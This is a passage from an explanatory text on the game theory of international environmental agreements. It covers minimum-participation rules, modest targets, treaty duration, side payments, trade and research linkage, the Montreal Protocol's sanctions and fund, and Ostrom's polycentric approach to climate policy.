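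Actual withdrawals count against the assumption that one exit ends a treaty. No other country followed the United States when it first left the Paris Agreement, and the Kyoto Protocol survived Canada's departure. Japan and Russia also refused new targets under Kyoto, but they announced this a year before Canada gave notice. These cases are weaker evidence on whether exits from a demanding treaty would spread. Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target, so the others had little to gain by following the United States out.

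## The view that the terms of a treaty can enlarge its membership

In the basic membership game, a treaty takes effect however few countries join, and its members then do whatever is best for them jointly. Negotiators can change both rules by requiring a certain number of ratifications before the treaty binds anyone and by asking members for less than the joint optimum. They can also choose how long the treaty lasts, or build it around a technology instead of emissions. Some economists argue that such terms can bring in many more countries.

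### Requiring a minimum number of members

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting substances. A rule like this can make a single country's decision pivotal. If a treaty in the ten-country example required all ten to ratify, one refusal would stop it, so a country would no longer gain by staying out.

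In a model by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (2009), countries hoping to free ride still agree to such a rule, and the minimum they choose sustains a treaty among some of them. One possible reason is that a country may not know whether it will end up inside the treaty or outside. If all ten countries are equally likely to be members, each can expect a tenth of the world total. That share is 14.3 with three members and 50 with ten.

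The main objection is that a high minimum, like the collapse that Chander and Tulkens assumed, may not be credible. If a treaty needs ten countries and only nine ratify, the nine would lose by letting it fail. They could lower the minimum or sign a new treaty among themselves, and a country that expects this will refuse to ratify. A minimum is credible when a smaller group would not want to act. In the earlier 150-country game where cooperating costs 2.5, two countries would lose by going ahead, so a minimum of three is credible, but three countries would have joined that treaty without it.

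McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested minimum participation in the laboratory. They put 72 people into groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could give up 10 to provide one unit of a public good, which paid each group member 4.5 on average. In half of the groups, every unit counted, so the group earned most if all six players contributed. In the other half, units beyond the third were worth nothing, so the group earned most if three players contributed and the other three free rode.

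In each round, the players first voted on the minimum and could see one another's choices as they did so. They then decided one at a time whether to join. Everyone could see how many had joined or refused, so a player knew when the agreement depended on them.

Where all six contributions counted, the groups adopted a minimum of six in 72% of rounds and met it in 95% of those. They achieved about 80% of the possible gain in earnings over no contributions. Groups where only three contributions counted achieved about a third of the possible gain. They adopted a minimum of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but an agreement formed in only 28 of those. In another 31 rounds they required all six players to join, although half of the contributions would be wasted.

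Most of the failures under a minimum of three were deliberate. In 29 of the 31, a player who had voted for a minimum of three or more refused to join when the agreement depended on them. Eighteen of these players had voted for exactly three. Where payoffs were equal, a member of a three-player agreement got 13.5, a free rider got 23.5, and everyone got 10 if no agreement formed. A player who blocked an agreement therefore gave up 3.5 and deprived each free rider of 13.5.

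McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of inequality. Players who dislike it may vote for a minimum of three, hoping that others will meet it, but still refuse to be one of the three. Since the groups stayed together, some may also have been pressing the others to take a turn. The 2015 journal article, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, suggests that concerns about fairness could obstruct real treaties that allow free riders. The experiment doesn't settle whether the minimum is credible, though, because players could not lower it after somebody refused.

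### Asking each member for less

Members of the basic treaty take full account of one another's benefits, which makes joining demanding. *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus 2008) shows that more modest targets can attract enough extra members to make the treaty more successful, although it cannot reach the best possible result. Success includes lower global emissions as well as higher welfare, as an earlier version, *Modesty pays* (Finus 2004), makes clear.

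The ten-country example shows how this can happen. Suppose each member maximises its own net benefit plus a fraction *λ* of every other member's. If *λ* is 1, this is the basic model, and if it is 0, members behave like outsiders. Each of *k* members abates 1 + *λ*(*k* − 1) units, and no member gains by leaving as long as

*k* ≤ 1 + 2/*λ*

At most three countries join the ambitious treaty, where *λ* is 1, while all ten join the modest one, where *λ* is 2/9. Each member abates three units under either treaty, so the modest treaty's larger membership raises total abatement from 16 units to 30. It closes about 40% of the gap between separate action and full cooperation, compared with 12% for the ambitious treaty.

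A country that left the modest treaty would save 4 in abatement costs. It would lose 2 in benefits by abating less itself and another 2 because the other nine would each relax their targets slightly, so it would only break even. If the nine kept abating three units each, the country would gain 2 by leaving. Even a modest treaty therefore needs targets that fall when a member leaves.

A treaty of this kind among 190 countries would still close only about 2% of the gap. Once all ten countries have joined, they would also be tempted to raise their targets to ten units, which would give each 50 instead of 25.5 if all of them stayed. But countries would then start to leave, so the members have to keep their targets below the level that would be best for them if membership were fixed.

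Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, use the same fraction, which they call the coefficient of cooperation, in a model where countries build up a public good over time and can join or leave a treaty at any moment. Treaties with a low coefficient are broader, shallower and shorter-lived than those with a high one. They find that the broader treaties still produce higher welfare and that every country prefers them. If the time horizon is finite, membership also grows over time.

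They compare the two kinds of treaty to Kyoto and Paris. They note, as a possible sign that the looser approach works better, that after the Paris Agreement one clean-energy fund rose by 1.4% and shares in the coal company Peabody Energy fell by 11.3%. Those prices reflect what investors expected, which may not be what governments went on to do. The model also assumes that costs and benefits are linear, which makes its results on membership over time so clear-cut. An earlier model by Rubio and Ulph found that membership shrinks as a pollutant accumulates.

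### Choosing how long the treaty lasts

In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) added clean technology to the membership game. Countries first decide whether to join, and the members then agree on emission limits and the treaty's length. A country can meet its limit by consuming less energy or by investing in clean energy, but new capacity is ready only in the next period.

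The treaty cannot specify how much each country invests in clean energy, which creates a hold-up problem. A country with plenty of clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the next treaty will set it a tighter limit. If the current treaty is about to expire, most of the benefit from a new investment will therefore go to the other countries. Each country then invests only as much as it would without a treaty. A long treaty avoids the problem, except in its last period.

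This affects what happens when a country refuses to join. The others can sign a permanent treaty without it, or sign for one period and wait for it to come back. To compare these options numerically, suppose countries can abate in two ways, by cutting consumption and by building clean technology, and that each has the payoffs of the ten-country example.

| | From cutting consumption | From clean technology | Total per period |
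|---|---|---|---|
| Each country, if all ten join for good | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The country that refuses, if the nine sign for one period | 81.5 | 9.5 | 91 |
| Each of the nine, if they sign for one period | 41.5 | 9.5 | 51 |
| Each of the nine, if they sign for good | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |

If the nine sign for only one period, nobody invests much in technology, so the country that refused gets 91 instead of 100, and it therefore joins. The nine prefer a short treaty if getting 51 for one period and 100 in every later period is better than getting 83 in every period. This is true if they value a payoff in the next period at more than about 65% of the same payoff now.

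If the treaty could specify investments, a short treaty would not reduce them. The country that refused to join would get 81.5 from each column, or 163 in total, and could still join a period later. In *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, his lecture notes on the model, Harstad shows that at most three countries then join. The same limit applies if negotiators fix the treaty's length before countries decide whether to join, because the remaining members can no longer respond to a refusal by shortening it. He concludes that Kyoto's lack of investment requirements was not necessarily a flaw, and that the countries that finally join should choose how long a treaty lasts.

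Technology must matter enough for the country that refuses to suffer when investment falls, but not so much that the others would rather sign for good than endure a period of low investment. Let *x* be the cost of clean technology relative to the cost of cutting consumption, and let *δ* be the value of the next period relative to this one. All *n* countries can join if

((*n* − 2)² − *δ*(*n* − 1)²)/(2*n* − 3) ≤ *x* ≤ *δ*(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3)

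With sixty countries and *δ* at 0.95, *x* must be between about 0.49 and 0.98. With 195 countries, no value of *x* works unless *δ* is at least 0.98. If a period lasts five years, a *δ* of at least 0.98 means discounting the future by no more than about 0.4% a year. Treaties of two or three countries also remain possible in all these cases, so favourable conditions don't ensure a large treaty.

In reply, Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) point out that some clean technology is quick to build. Solar and onshore wind farms take less than two years, whereas offshore wind farms take between four and thirteen. If a period lasts five or ten years, a country can build solar panels and use them before the treaty expires. It has no reason to hold back, so countries can no longer use a short treaty to threaten low investment in solar power.

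If we add a quick technology to the table, with the payoffs of the ten-country example, a country gets 150 inside the full treaty and 172.5 by staying out for a period, so it stays out. If the quick technology mattered more than twice as much as the slow one, at most three countries would join. Eichner and Kollenbach cite 2019 costs of $57 per megawatt-hour for solar power, $50 for onshore wind and $89 for offshore wind, which suggests that the quick technologies are also the cheap ones. They accept the logic of the hold-up argument but show that it applies less widely than it first seemed. But their reply depends on the length of a period, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

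### Waiting for the missing country

Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, argue that large treaties can form without a hold-up problem or a choice of duration. In their basic model, countries can sign one permanent treaty. If the members in a given period decide not to sign, every country acts alone that period, and talks resume in the next.

In the ten-country example, this gives a possible answer to the objection against high minimums. If one country refuses, the other nine can sign without it and get 41.5 each indefinitely, or they can accept 9.5 each for one period and then get 50 each under the full treaty. They prefer to wait if they value a payoff next period at more than 0.79 of the same payoff now. The country that refused would then lose 40.5 and gain nothing, so it joins at the start.

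Waiting is harder to justify in a large group, where one missing country makes little difference. In the simplest version of the model, each cooperating country adds *b* to everyone's payoff and pays *c*. A treaty of *k* countries is possible if

*c*/*b* ≤ *k* < *c*/*b* + 1/(1 − *δ*)

Let *b* be 1 and *c* be 2.5, as in the earlier 150-country example where only three joined. With *δ* at 0.9, the treaty can now have anywhere from three to twelve members. All 150 countries can join only if *δ* exceeds 0.993. Within the possible range, the outcome depends on what countries expect. They will wait for a twelfth member if they expect a treaty of twelve, but will sign with three if they expect only three.

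This version assumes that countries know who is supposed to join. If members are chosen at random instead, one that refuses to sign may be an outsider the next time and benefit from protection that others provide. Members will therefore sign only a treaty large enough to make up for losing that opportunity. So patient countries can still form large treaties, but for a different reason.

The result also depends on what countries may do while they wait. If the nine could sign an ordinary one-period treaty, the country that refused would get 81.5 for that period and would again gain by refusing. Kováč and Schmidt still find large treaties when they allow short-term agreements, but they model the negotiation of those agreements slightly differently from Battaglini and Harstad.

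### Technologies that work better when others use them

Some technologies become more useful or cheaper as more countries adopt them. Suppose adopting a clean technology costs a country 20 and earns that country 3 for every adopter, including itself. Leaving the climate benefit aside, a country that adopted it alone would lose 17. If six countries had already adopted it, a seventh would gain 1, and if all ten adopted it, each would gain 10.

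This is an assurance game, and a minimum participation rule is more useful here than in the earlier examples. If the treaty takes effect only once seven countries join, no country risks adopting the technology too early, and after seven have adopted it, the other three will want to adopt it too.

Barrett concluded in 2006 that treaties on breakthrough technologies generally face the same participation problem as treaties on emissions, except when the technology has increasing returns of this kind. Michael Hoel and Aart de Zeeuw were more hopeful in 2010 because they let research spending reduce the cost of adoption. Many ways of cutting emissions lack such returns. For example, capturing and burying a power station's carbon dioxide benefits a country mainly through the climate, so the country still does better if others pay to do it. A treaty built around one technology could also commit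 its members to a poor choice.

### How far the results depend on details

Modest targets reduce the burden of membership, while the other designs leave a country worse off if it refuses to join. In the basic game, the remaining members respond to an exit only by abating a little less. In these other designs, they abandon the treaty, delay it, or stop investing in clean technology, or the country that refuses a breakthrough treaty misses the technology's benefits. Except when the penalty is missing those benefits, carrying out the threat also hurts the countries that make it, and the threat deters refusal only if they would rather carry it out than go ahead with a smaller treaty.

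The models also lead to conflicting advice. Battaglini and Harstad conclude that a large treaty should last a long time and leave its members free to choose their own investments. Colombo and colleagues find instead that large treaties are short-lived. The results differ partly because countries in the first model cannot leave before the treaty expires, while those in the second can leave at any time. Treaties usually allow withdrawal after notice, which matches neither assumption exactly.

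Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that small changes in such rules can greatly alter their results, but they suggest that real negotiations may be just as sensitive. They say this may be why the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 failed and the Paris talks of 2015 succeeded, after governments had switched from negotiating targets to making national pledges. If real negotiations are that sensitive, their rules deserve the attention diplomats give them. But the models would be a poor guide to choosing those rules, since a detail left out of a model could reverse the conclusion about which rules work best.

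## The view that payments and linked issues can buy participation

Negotiators can also make signing a treaty more attractive without changing its environmental terms. They can offer a country money, which economists call a side payment, or make another benefit, such as access to their markets, conditional on joining, which is called issue linkage.

### Why payments need unequal countries

Payments among members redistribute a treaty's gains without adding to them. They can hold a treaty together only if the members' combined payoff is at least the sum of what each would get by leaving alone. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, uses this as the test of stability. If a treaty passes, it can give every member what that member would get by leaving and still have something to share out. (The transfer rule that Chander and Tulkens proposed for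 the gamma-core faces an easier test, since it assumes that one exit ends the treaty.)

Identical countries gain nothing from such payments. In the ten-country example, a treaty with four members gives them 56 in total, but they would need 62 to stay, because each could get 15.5 by leaving. The three members of the stable treaty could pay a fourth country 1.5 to join, which would leave each of the three with 13.5 instead of 11.5. But any of the three could then get 15.5 by leaving, so the offer works only if they have committed to staying. Carraro and Siniscalco showed in 1993 that committed countries can enlarge a treaty by paying others to join. Finus objects that this result follows almost trivially from assuming commitment, and that such commitment has no place in a theory of self-enforcing treaties.

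Now suppose the countries benefit differently from abatement. A unit is still worth 10 to the world, but it is worth 7.3 to one large country and only 0.3 to each of the other nine. Every country has the same abatement costs, so each still abates ten units under a full treaty.

| | Full treaty without payments | If that country alone leaves | Full treaty with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 680 | 204 | 264 |
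| Each small country | −20 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Sum for all ten | 500 | 440 | 500 |

Without payments, no small country would stay in a treaty with the large one, because the treaty would require far more abatement than the small country thinks worthwhile. But the full treaty yields a total payoff of 500, which exceeds the 440 obtained by adding up what each of the ten countries would get if it alone left. The large country can therefore pay each of the others about 46, making them as well off as if they had left, and still do better than if it left.

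This works only if the countries are very unequal. In this example, the full treaty passes the test only if the large country receives at least 68% of the world's benefit. With many more countries, it would need about 71%, and no country receives close to that share of the benefit from a stable climate. If countries differed only in their abatement costs, the limit would still be three members, even with payments.

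Other models support parts of this view. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* finds that without side payments, differences between countries have no important effect on cooperation. Sartzetakis (2018), reviewing this work, reports that with payments, cooperation increases as damage becomes more unequal across countries. McGinty lets both costs and benefits vary and finds that the differences create gains from trading pollution permits, which make leaving an agreement less attractive.

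*Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) applies McGinty's extension of Barrett's 1997 and 2001 work to space debris. Its twelve countries and groups of countries launch different numbers of satellites, and each decides how many to equip to leave orbit at the end of their working lives. With payments, 1,280 of the 4,096 possible coalitions are stable. The best consists of the three largest launchers and the three smallest, and it leads to 46% of the abatement that a full treaty would achieve. Based on the paper's inputs, countries acting separately would achieve about 19%.

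For climate change, the most hopeful result comes from Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus, who designed payments to make the best possible agreements self-enforcing in *Optimal transfers and participation decisions in international environmental agreements*. In a 2005 version, Carraro and colleagues used a model of the climate and the economy to show that suitable payments might get almost all countries to sign. But Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, find that their payment rule is not always optimal once countries can renegotiate. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis model two types of country and find that payments bring in more of the countries that suffer little from pollution but barely reduce total emissions.

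One difficulty is that paying for abatement is itself a public good. Suppose ten countries suffer equally from pollution that only other countries can reduce, and those other countries do not care about it. Any number of polluters will sell cuts at cost, but in the model used here, at most two victims will join to buy them. If three joined, each would get 1.5 after paying its share, but any of them could get 2 by leaving the other two to pay.

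### Whether an offer of payment keeps countries out

A treaty's members may also want to pay outsiders to cut pollution. Once membership is settled, this can benefit everyone, because the outsiders may have cheap ways to make cuts. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, point out that countries will anticipate the offer when they decide whether to sign. A signatory pays for its own cuts and helps pay for other countries' cuts, while an outsider is fully compensated for its cuts.

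In their model, countries that stay out also suffer a loss unrelated to the environment, such as damage to their reputation, and this loss grows with the number of signatories. In their example with 100 countries, 54 sign if there are no payments to outsiders, and only three sign if there are. If the best policy for the world would reduce emissions from about 100 to 40, the treaty with 54 signatories reduces them to 82.2. With payments, every country makes some cuts, but they are so small that emissions fall only to 97.6. When eight countries or fewer share the problem, they all sign with or without payments.

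The result depends on a reputational cost high enough to attract many signatories. If we remove that cost from the example, three countries sign without payments and two sign with them. Emissions then fall to 98.2 with payments and hardly at all without them. Payments to outsiders therefore do the most harm to a treaty that many countries would have joined anyway.

A treaty can avoid the problem by paying only countries that sign, as in McGinty's scheme, though a country may still delay signing to get a larger payment. Refusing all payments to outsiders is hard because, once the treaty exists, members gain by buying cheap emissions cuts from them.

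### Linking one game to another

Governments deal with one another on many matters at once, so they can sometimes exchange concessions instead of money. *Interconnected games and international environmental problems* (Folmer, Mouche and Ragland, 1993) models this by combining separate repeated games into one. If a country breaks an agreement in one game, its partner can respond in all of them.

Suppose a country has a discount factor of 0.8, meaning that each period of delay multiplies the value it places on a payoff by 0.8. Losing 1 in every future period is then as bad as losing 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 4 today.

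| | Gain from defecting now | Loss in each later period | Value of that loss today | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution game | 5 | 1 | 4 | Defect |
| Trade game | 1 | 2 | 8 | Cooperate |
| Both games linked | 6 | 3 | 12 | Cooperate |

If the two issues are treated separately, the country pollutes and keeps its trade agreement. If its partner will end cooperation on both after a breach of either, the country cooperates on both. The country would lose 7 more from the end of trade cooperation than it would gain by breaching the trade agreement, and linking the issues uses this surplus to deter pollution.

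Linkage cannot help if there is no surplus. With two copies of the pollution game, the country would gain 10 by defecting in both and lose 8, so it would still defect. Folmer and von Mouche (2007), in *Linking of Repeated Games*, prove more generally that linking identical games makes no additional cooperative outcomes possible. The best candidates for linkage are games in which the countries' strengths differ and roughly offset each other.

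In one of their examples, joint cooperation gives A 2 and B 1. If only B cooperated, A would get 5 and B would lose 1. The total would be higher, but B would never accept this deal on its own. A second game has the same payoffs with the countries' positions reversed. If only B cooperates in the first game and only A cooperates in the second, each gets 4 overall, compared with 3 from joint cooperation in both games.

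Folmer and von Mouche cite a deal between the European Union and Russia as a real case of linked issues. In 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol later that year. Because the United States had refused to join, the Protocol could not take effect without Russia's ratification.

Laboratory evidence is less encouraging. In *Multigame Contact*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2024) had each participant play two repeated prisoners' dilemmas, either with the same partner or with a different partner in each. Contrary to the theory, playing both games with the same partner did not raise the overall rate of cooperation. The working-paper version, by Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, reports that people often linked the games, which made them more likely to cooperate in both but less likely to cooperate in only one.

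### Withholding research or trade

A climate treaty can attract members by offering benefits that, unlike a stable climate, can be withheld from outsiders. In the 1990s Carraro and Siniscalco proposed linking environmental treaties to cooperation on research, whose results only members would share. In the original ten-country example, a country gains 31.5 by leaving the full treaty. If shared research were worth more than that to each member, and the others withheld it from any country that left, no country would leave.

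The threat to withhold research is least convincing for clean technology, because members would benefit from letting an outsider use their new solar panels to cut its emissions. Research unrelated to pollution does not have this drawback, but members would still have to prefer excluding the outsider to having it as a research partner.

In another paper from 1997, Barrett argued that a credible threat to ban trade with non-members could sustain full cooperation. Suppose each country in the ten-country example gains 4 from trade with each partner. Treaty members trade only with one another, and so do outsiders.

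| Other countries already in the treaty | A country gets by joining | It gets by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 39.5 |
| 6 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 9 | 86 | 81.5 |

With fewer than six members, no other country wants to join, because any trade it gained would not make up for the larger cuts required. Once there are more than six, every remaining country gains by joining. Trade sanctions turn the decision to join into an assurance game. As with technologies that work better when others use them, a minimum of seven members would protect countries from joining too early.

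The members also have to be willing to impose the ban. Hoel and Schneider note that trade sanctions are likely to affect the countries inside a treaty too. If one country leaves the full treaty, each of the other nine loses 4 per period by enforcing the ban. Each would gain 8.5 per period if the country returned, so the ban is worthwhile if it brings the country back quickly. If they expect the country to hold out indefinitely, they would do better to keep trading. A treaty of three would have an even weaker threat, because each member would give up trade worth 28.

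### How the Montreal Protocol combined the two

The Montreal Protocol has both trade sanctions and payments. Article 4 required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990, and members stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members in 1993. Members also restricted imports from non-members of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The treaty also let members consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but they decided in 1993 that this was impractical. A non-member could escape the sanctions by showing that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

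These bans were more credible than the one in the ten-country example. They covered a small part of world trade, and companies in member countries stood to gain from selling substitutes without competition from cheap CFCs made elsewhere. The bans also prevented production from moving to non-members, which would have undone some of the members' cuts. Enforcing them was therefore partly in the members' interest even if no outsider joined.

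The bans were less of a threat to China and India, which had home markets large enough to support their own production. The 1987 text gave a ten-year delay to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person, but China and India still stayed out and asked for money. In London in 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the agreed extra cost to developing countries of giving up the chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

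Only members can receive money from the fund, so it does not create the reward for staying out permanently that Hoel and Schneider feared. But China and India got better terms by waiting. The treaty also gives the payers a reason to keep paying, because it acknowledges that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on the promised help. This matters because, as Finus notes, large sums have gone unpaid under environmental protocols that provide for transfers.

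Private traders continued to cheat despite sanctions and payments. Hauer and Runge (1997), in *Trade-Environment Linkages in the Resolution of Transboundary Externalities*, reported that illegal trade in the banned chemicals was growing rapidly.

Delegates to a meeting of the Montreal Protocol suggested the treaty as a model for the climate negotiations in Kyoto. The Kyoto Protocol resembled it in several ways, but Barrett points out that Kyoto had no mechanism to deter free riding. Montreal's trade bans would have been difficult to copy. Almost every product takes energy to make, most of it from fossil fuels, so a similar ban would have covered much of world trade. The Montreal members had already found it impractical to trace a few chemicals through the manufacture of other goods.

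### What linkage can cost

Hauer and Runge warn that linkage can endanger the agreement it draws on. They treat pollution as a prisoners' dilemma and trade as an assurance game, in which each country will open its markets if it expects the other to. Suppose two countries get 100 each if both open their markets, a country that opens alone loses 50, and one that stays closed gets 0. A country will then open its markets if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the other will.

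If this trade agreement is linked to the joint pollution project from the first section, each country must either cooperate on both or refuse both. In the pollution project, each country gets 25 if both contribute, while a free rider gets 100 and a country that contributes alone loses 50. Under the linked agreement, if the other country cooperates, a country gets 125 by cooperating and 100 by refusing. If the other refuses, it loses 100 by cooperating and gets 0 by refusing. It will therefore cooperate only if it thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the other will. Linkage makes cooperation on pollution possible, but countries that are fairly confident in each other, though less than 80%, might lose a trade agreement they would otherwise have made.

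If open trade were worth 60 instead of 100, each country would get 85 by cooperating on both matters, but either could get 100 by refusing while the other cooperated. The linked game would then be a prisoners' dilemma, and the countries would lose the trade agreement without reducing pollution. Hauer and Runge think this added risk explains why trade officials resist environmental conditions, which they fear will increase protectionism.

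Linkage also gives negotiators more to settle at once. *How to cooperate in the emissions game* observes that payments and research cooperation may well increase participation, but would make the agreement more complex. The added complexity is sometimes worth accepting. In 1992, presidential candidate Bill Clinton agreed to support the North American Free Trade Agreement only if it had an environmental side agreement. Hauer and Runge report that environmental groups would otherwise have opposed the deal in Congress.

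A country facing sanctions may also retaliate. In 2012 the European Union began requiring airlines to hold emission permits for all flights to and from its airports, including those of foreign airlines. The United States passed a law allowing its government to forbid American airlines from complying, and Airbus said that China was holding up aircraft orders. That November, the EU suspended the requirement for flights to and from countries outside Europe.

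## The view that many overlapping efforts work better than one global regime

Minimum membership rules, payments and trade bans are ways of getting countries into one agreement. When the global climate talks stalled, some scholars began to ask what smaller groups could do in the meantime. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (Cole 2015) credits Elinor Ostrom with leading this work. Ostrom was a political scientist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water, and won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2009. Her World Bank background paper from that October, *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom 2009), argued that households, cities, firms, regions and nations should all act on the climate without waiting for a global solution.

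Ostrom called this approach polycentric, meaning that many centres of decision at several levels make rules, each partly independent of the others. In a journal version of the argument, *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she said that polycentric systems were no panacea and called a treaty a vital missing step. But she thought that doing nothing until governments agreed on one was the riskiest course for everybody.

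### An idea from city government

The term comes from an article on American cities by Elinor's husband Vincent and two colleagues (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961). At the time, a large city and its suburbs might have dozens of separate governments. Reformers called this chaos and wanted a single metropolitan authority, which the article nicknamed "Gargantua".

The three authors replied that public services differ in scale. A playground matters to one neighbourhood, but Pasadena could not clear its smog alone, because the polluted air covered much of southern California. Counties and then the state had to take over. The three argued that separate governments could still work as a system if they competed, made contracts with one another, or took their disputes to a central body.

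Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later tested the idea on police forces. They never found a large department that gave residents better direct services than smaller departments in the same metropolitan area. In a study of 80 such areas, they also found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. Ostrom saw a parallel with the climate, where many analysts again assumed that only the largest scale mattered. The parallel is imperfect, because a police patrol mostly benefits the people who pay for it, while a city that cuts its emissions shares the climate benefit with the whole world.

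### What Ostrom found in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems

The theory behind the prisoners' dilemma predicts that people sharing a resource will ruin it unless somebody outside the group stops them. Ostrom found many groups that had protected a shared resource without outside enforcement. In Alanya, Turkey, where fishers had fought over the best spots, their cooperative listed the fishing sites and assigned them by lot. Each boat then moved to the next site every day, so all of them got a turn at the best ones. A fisher whose turn it was had a strong incentive to watch for intruders. In Nepal, irrigation systems run by farmers generally delivered water more fairly and produced more food than those run by a government agency, even though the agency's systems were better engineered.

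In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who take more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
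5. Penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious breaches.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Large systems have several layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that bore on these principles and found them well supported. Monitoring seems especially important. In a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, Ostrom and two colleagues found that forests were in better condition where the users regularly checked for rule-breaking. Regular checking mattered more than how close-knit the group was, how much it depended on the forest, or whether it had a formal organisation.

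Ostrom also gave examples of large authorities failing. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the cod were about to collapse, but the Canadian government trusted its own model, which scientists later found to be flawed. The cod collapsed in 1992. Wider national fishing zones brought most fisheries under the control of single governments, but this did not always help, because many of those governments then subsidised bigger fleets.

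These cases refute the claim that people never cooperate without outside enforcement. We can't use them to estimate how often cooperation fails, because groups that quickly ruined their resource leave less to study. The first principle is also hard to apply to the atmosphere, since nobody can keep a polluter out of it.

### Why anyone would cut emissions first

Ostrom thought local climate efforts could work partly because they bring local benefits. Insulation lowers a family's heating bill, and cleaner traffic improves a city's air. The main obstacle is often the initial cost, which a local government can help with. In 2008, Berkeley, California, offered to pay for solar panels and insulation and let owners repay the money over 20 years through their property tax. Applicants claimed the first $1.5 million within ten minutes.

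Local benefits give countries a reason to act without a treaty, but in the ten-country example they don't reduce the loss from acting separately. A country acting alone abates 40 units because each unit is worth 10 to it. If each unit also brings cleaner air at home worth another 10, each country abates 80 units, and its net benefit rises from 3,800 to 8,000. But full cooperation would now give each country 24,200 instead of 20,000, so free riding still leaves each country 16,200 worse off. A self-enforcing treaty would still have only three members.

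Ostrom also argued that people will make sacrifices for the common good if they trust others to do the same. She thought a policy made only at the global level would struggle to build that trust. If people fear being "suckers", they put their effort into appearing to comply. In smaller groups, they can talk to one another and see who is doing their share. A utility in Sacramento sent 35,000 customers a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours', and those customers used 2% less energy than other customers.

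She also valued experimentation, because nobody knew in advance which policies would cut emissions cheaply. Different places could try different policies and copy what worked. A later paper, *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, adds that competition among decision makers gives the polycentric approach an advantage over central direction by national governments.

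A single worldwide scheme can repeat an expensive mistake everywhere. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies in developing countries could earn credits by cutting emissions and sell them to industrial countries. Some refrigerant factories earned almost twice as much from destroying HFC-23, a by-product and powerful greenhouse gas, as from selling refrigerants. Ostrom cites an estimate that buyers paid €4.7 billion for cuts that cost about €100 million. But she acknowledged that programmes at every scale, including local ones, had produced both successes and disasters.

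### The regime complex and catalytic cooperation

Robert Keohane and David Victor applied similar reasoning to agreements between states in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). A regime complex is a loosely connected set of institutions that deal with the same problem, with none in charge. For the climate, it includes the United Nations talks, the G20, development banks and deals between pairs of countries. Keohane and Victor thought that governments' interests differed too much to create one comprehensive regime. They saw advantages in the looser arrangement because governments can use different rules for different parts of the problem and change the rules for one part without reopening the rest.

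In a later example, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of greenhouse gases that does little harm to the ozone layer. They could use the treaty's existing fund and trade rules, and did not have to settle what to do about coal. Keohane and Victor also warned that separate institutions could work against one another, and that a regime complex might produce only confusion.

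Thomas Hale goes further in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020). He argues that the main difficulty is getting the first countries to act, rather than preventing free riding, when three conditions hold: countries gain some private benefit from acting, they differ in how much they want to act, and early action makes later action cheaper.

To see how this could work, suppose a clean technology costs 10 to adopt and becomes cheaper by 1 each time a country adopts it. Ten countries value it at 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The keenest country is just willing to adopt at a price of 10, which lowers the price to 9 and brings in the second, and eventually all ten adopt. If the keenest country valued the technology at only 9, nobody would start. A subsidy of 1 to that country would then be enough to bring in all ten. (In the breakthrough technologies discussed earlier, identical countries had to move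 together. Here one country can go first because it wants the technology more than the others do.)

Solar power fits this account well. Germany, Japan and a few others subsidised panels when they were expensive, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply, and countries with little interest in the climate now buy them. But every country eventually wants solar power for its own sake. Capturing carbon dioxide from a cement works may get cheaper with practice, but it will still cost money and bring the country little apart from a better climate, so free riding remains a problem for cuts of this kind.

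### Several treaties in place of one

Game theorists have also asked whether several smaller treaties could achieve more than a single global one. In *Regional versus Global Cooperation for Climate Control* (2006), Geir Asheim and three colleagues found that two regional agreements can keep more countries cooperating than one global treaty can.

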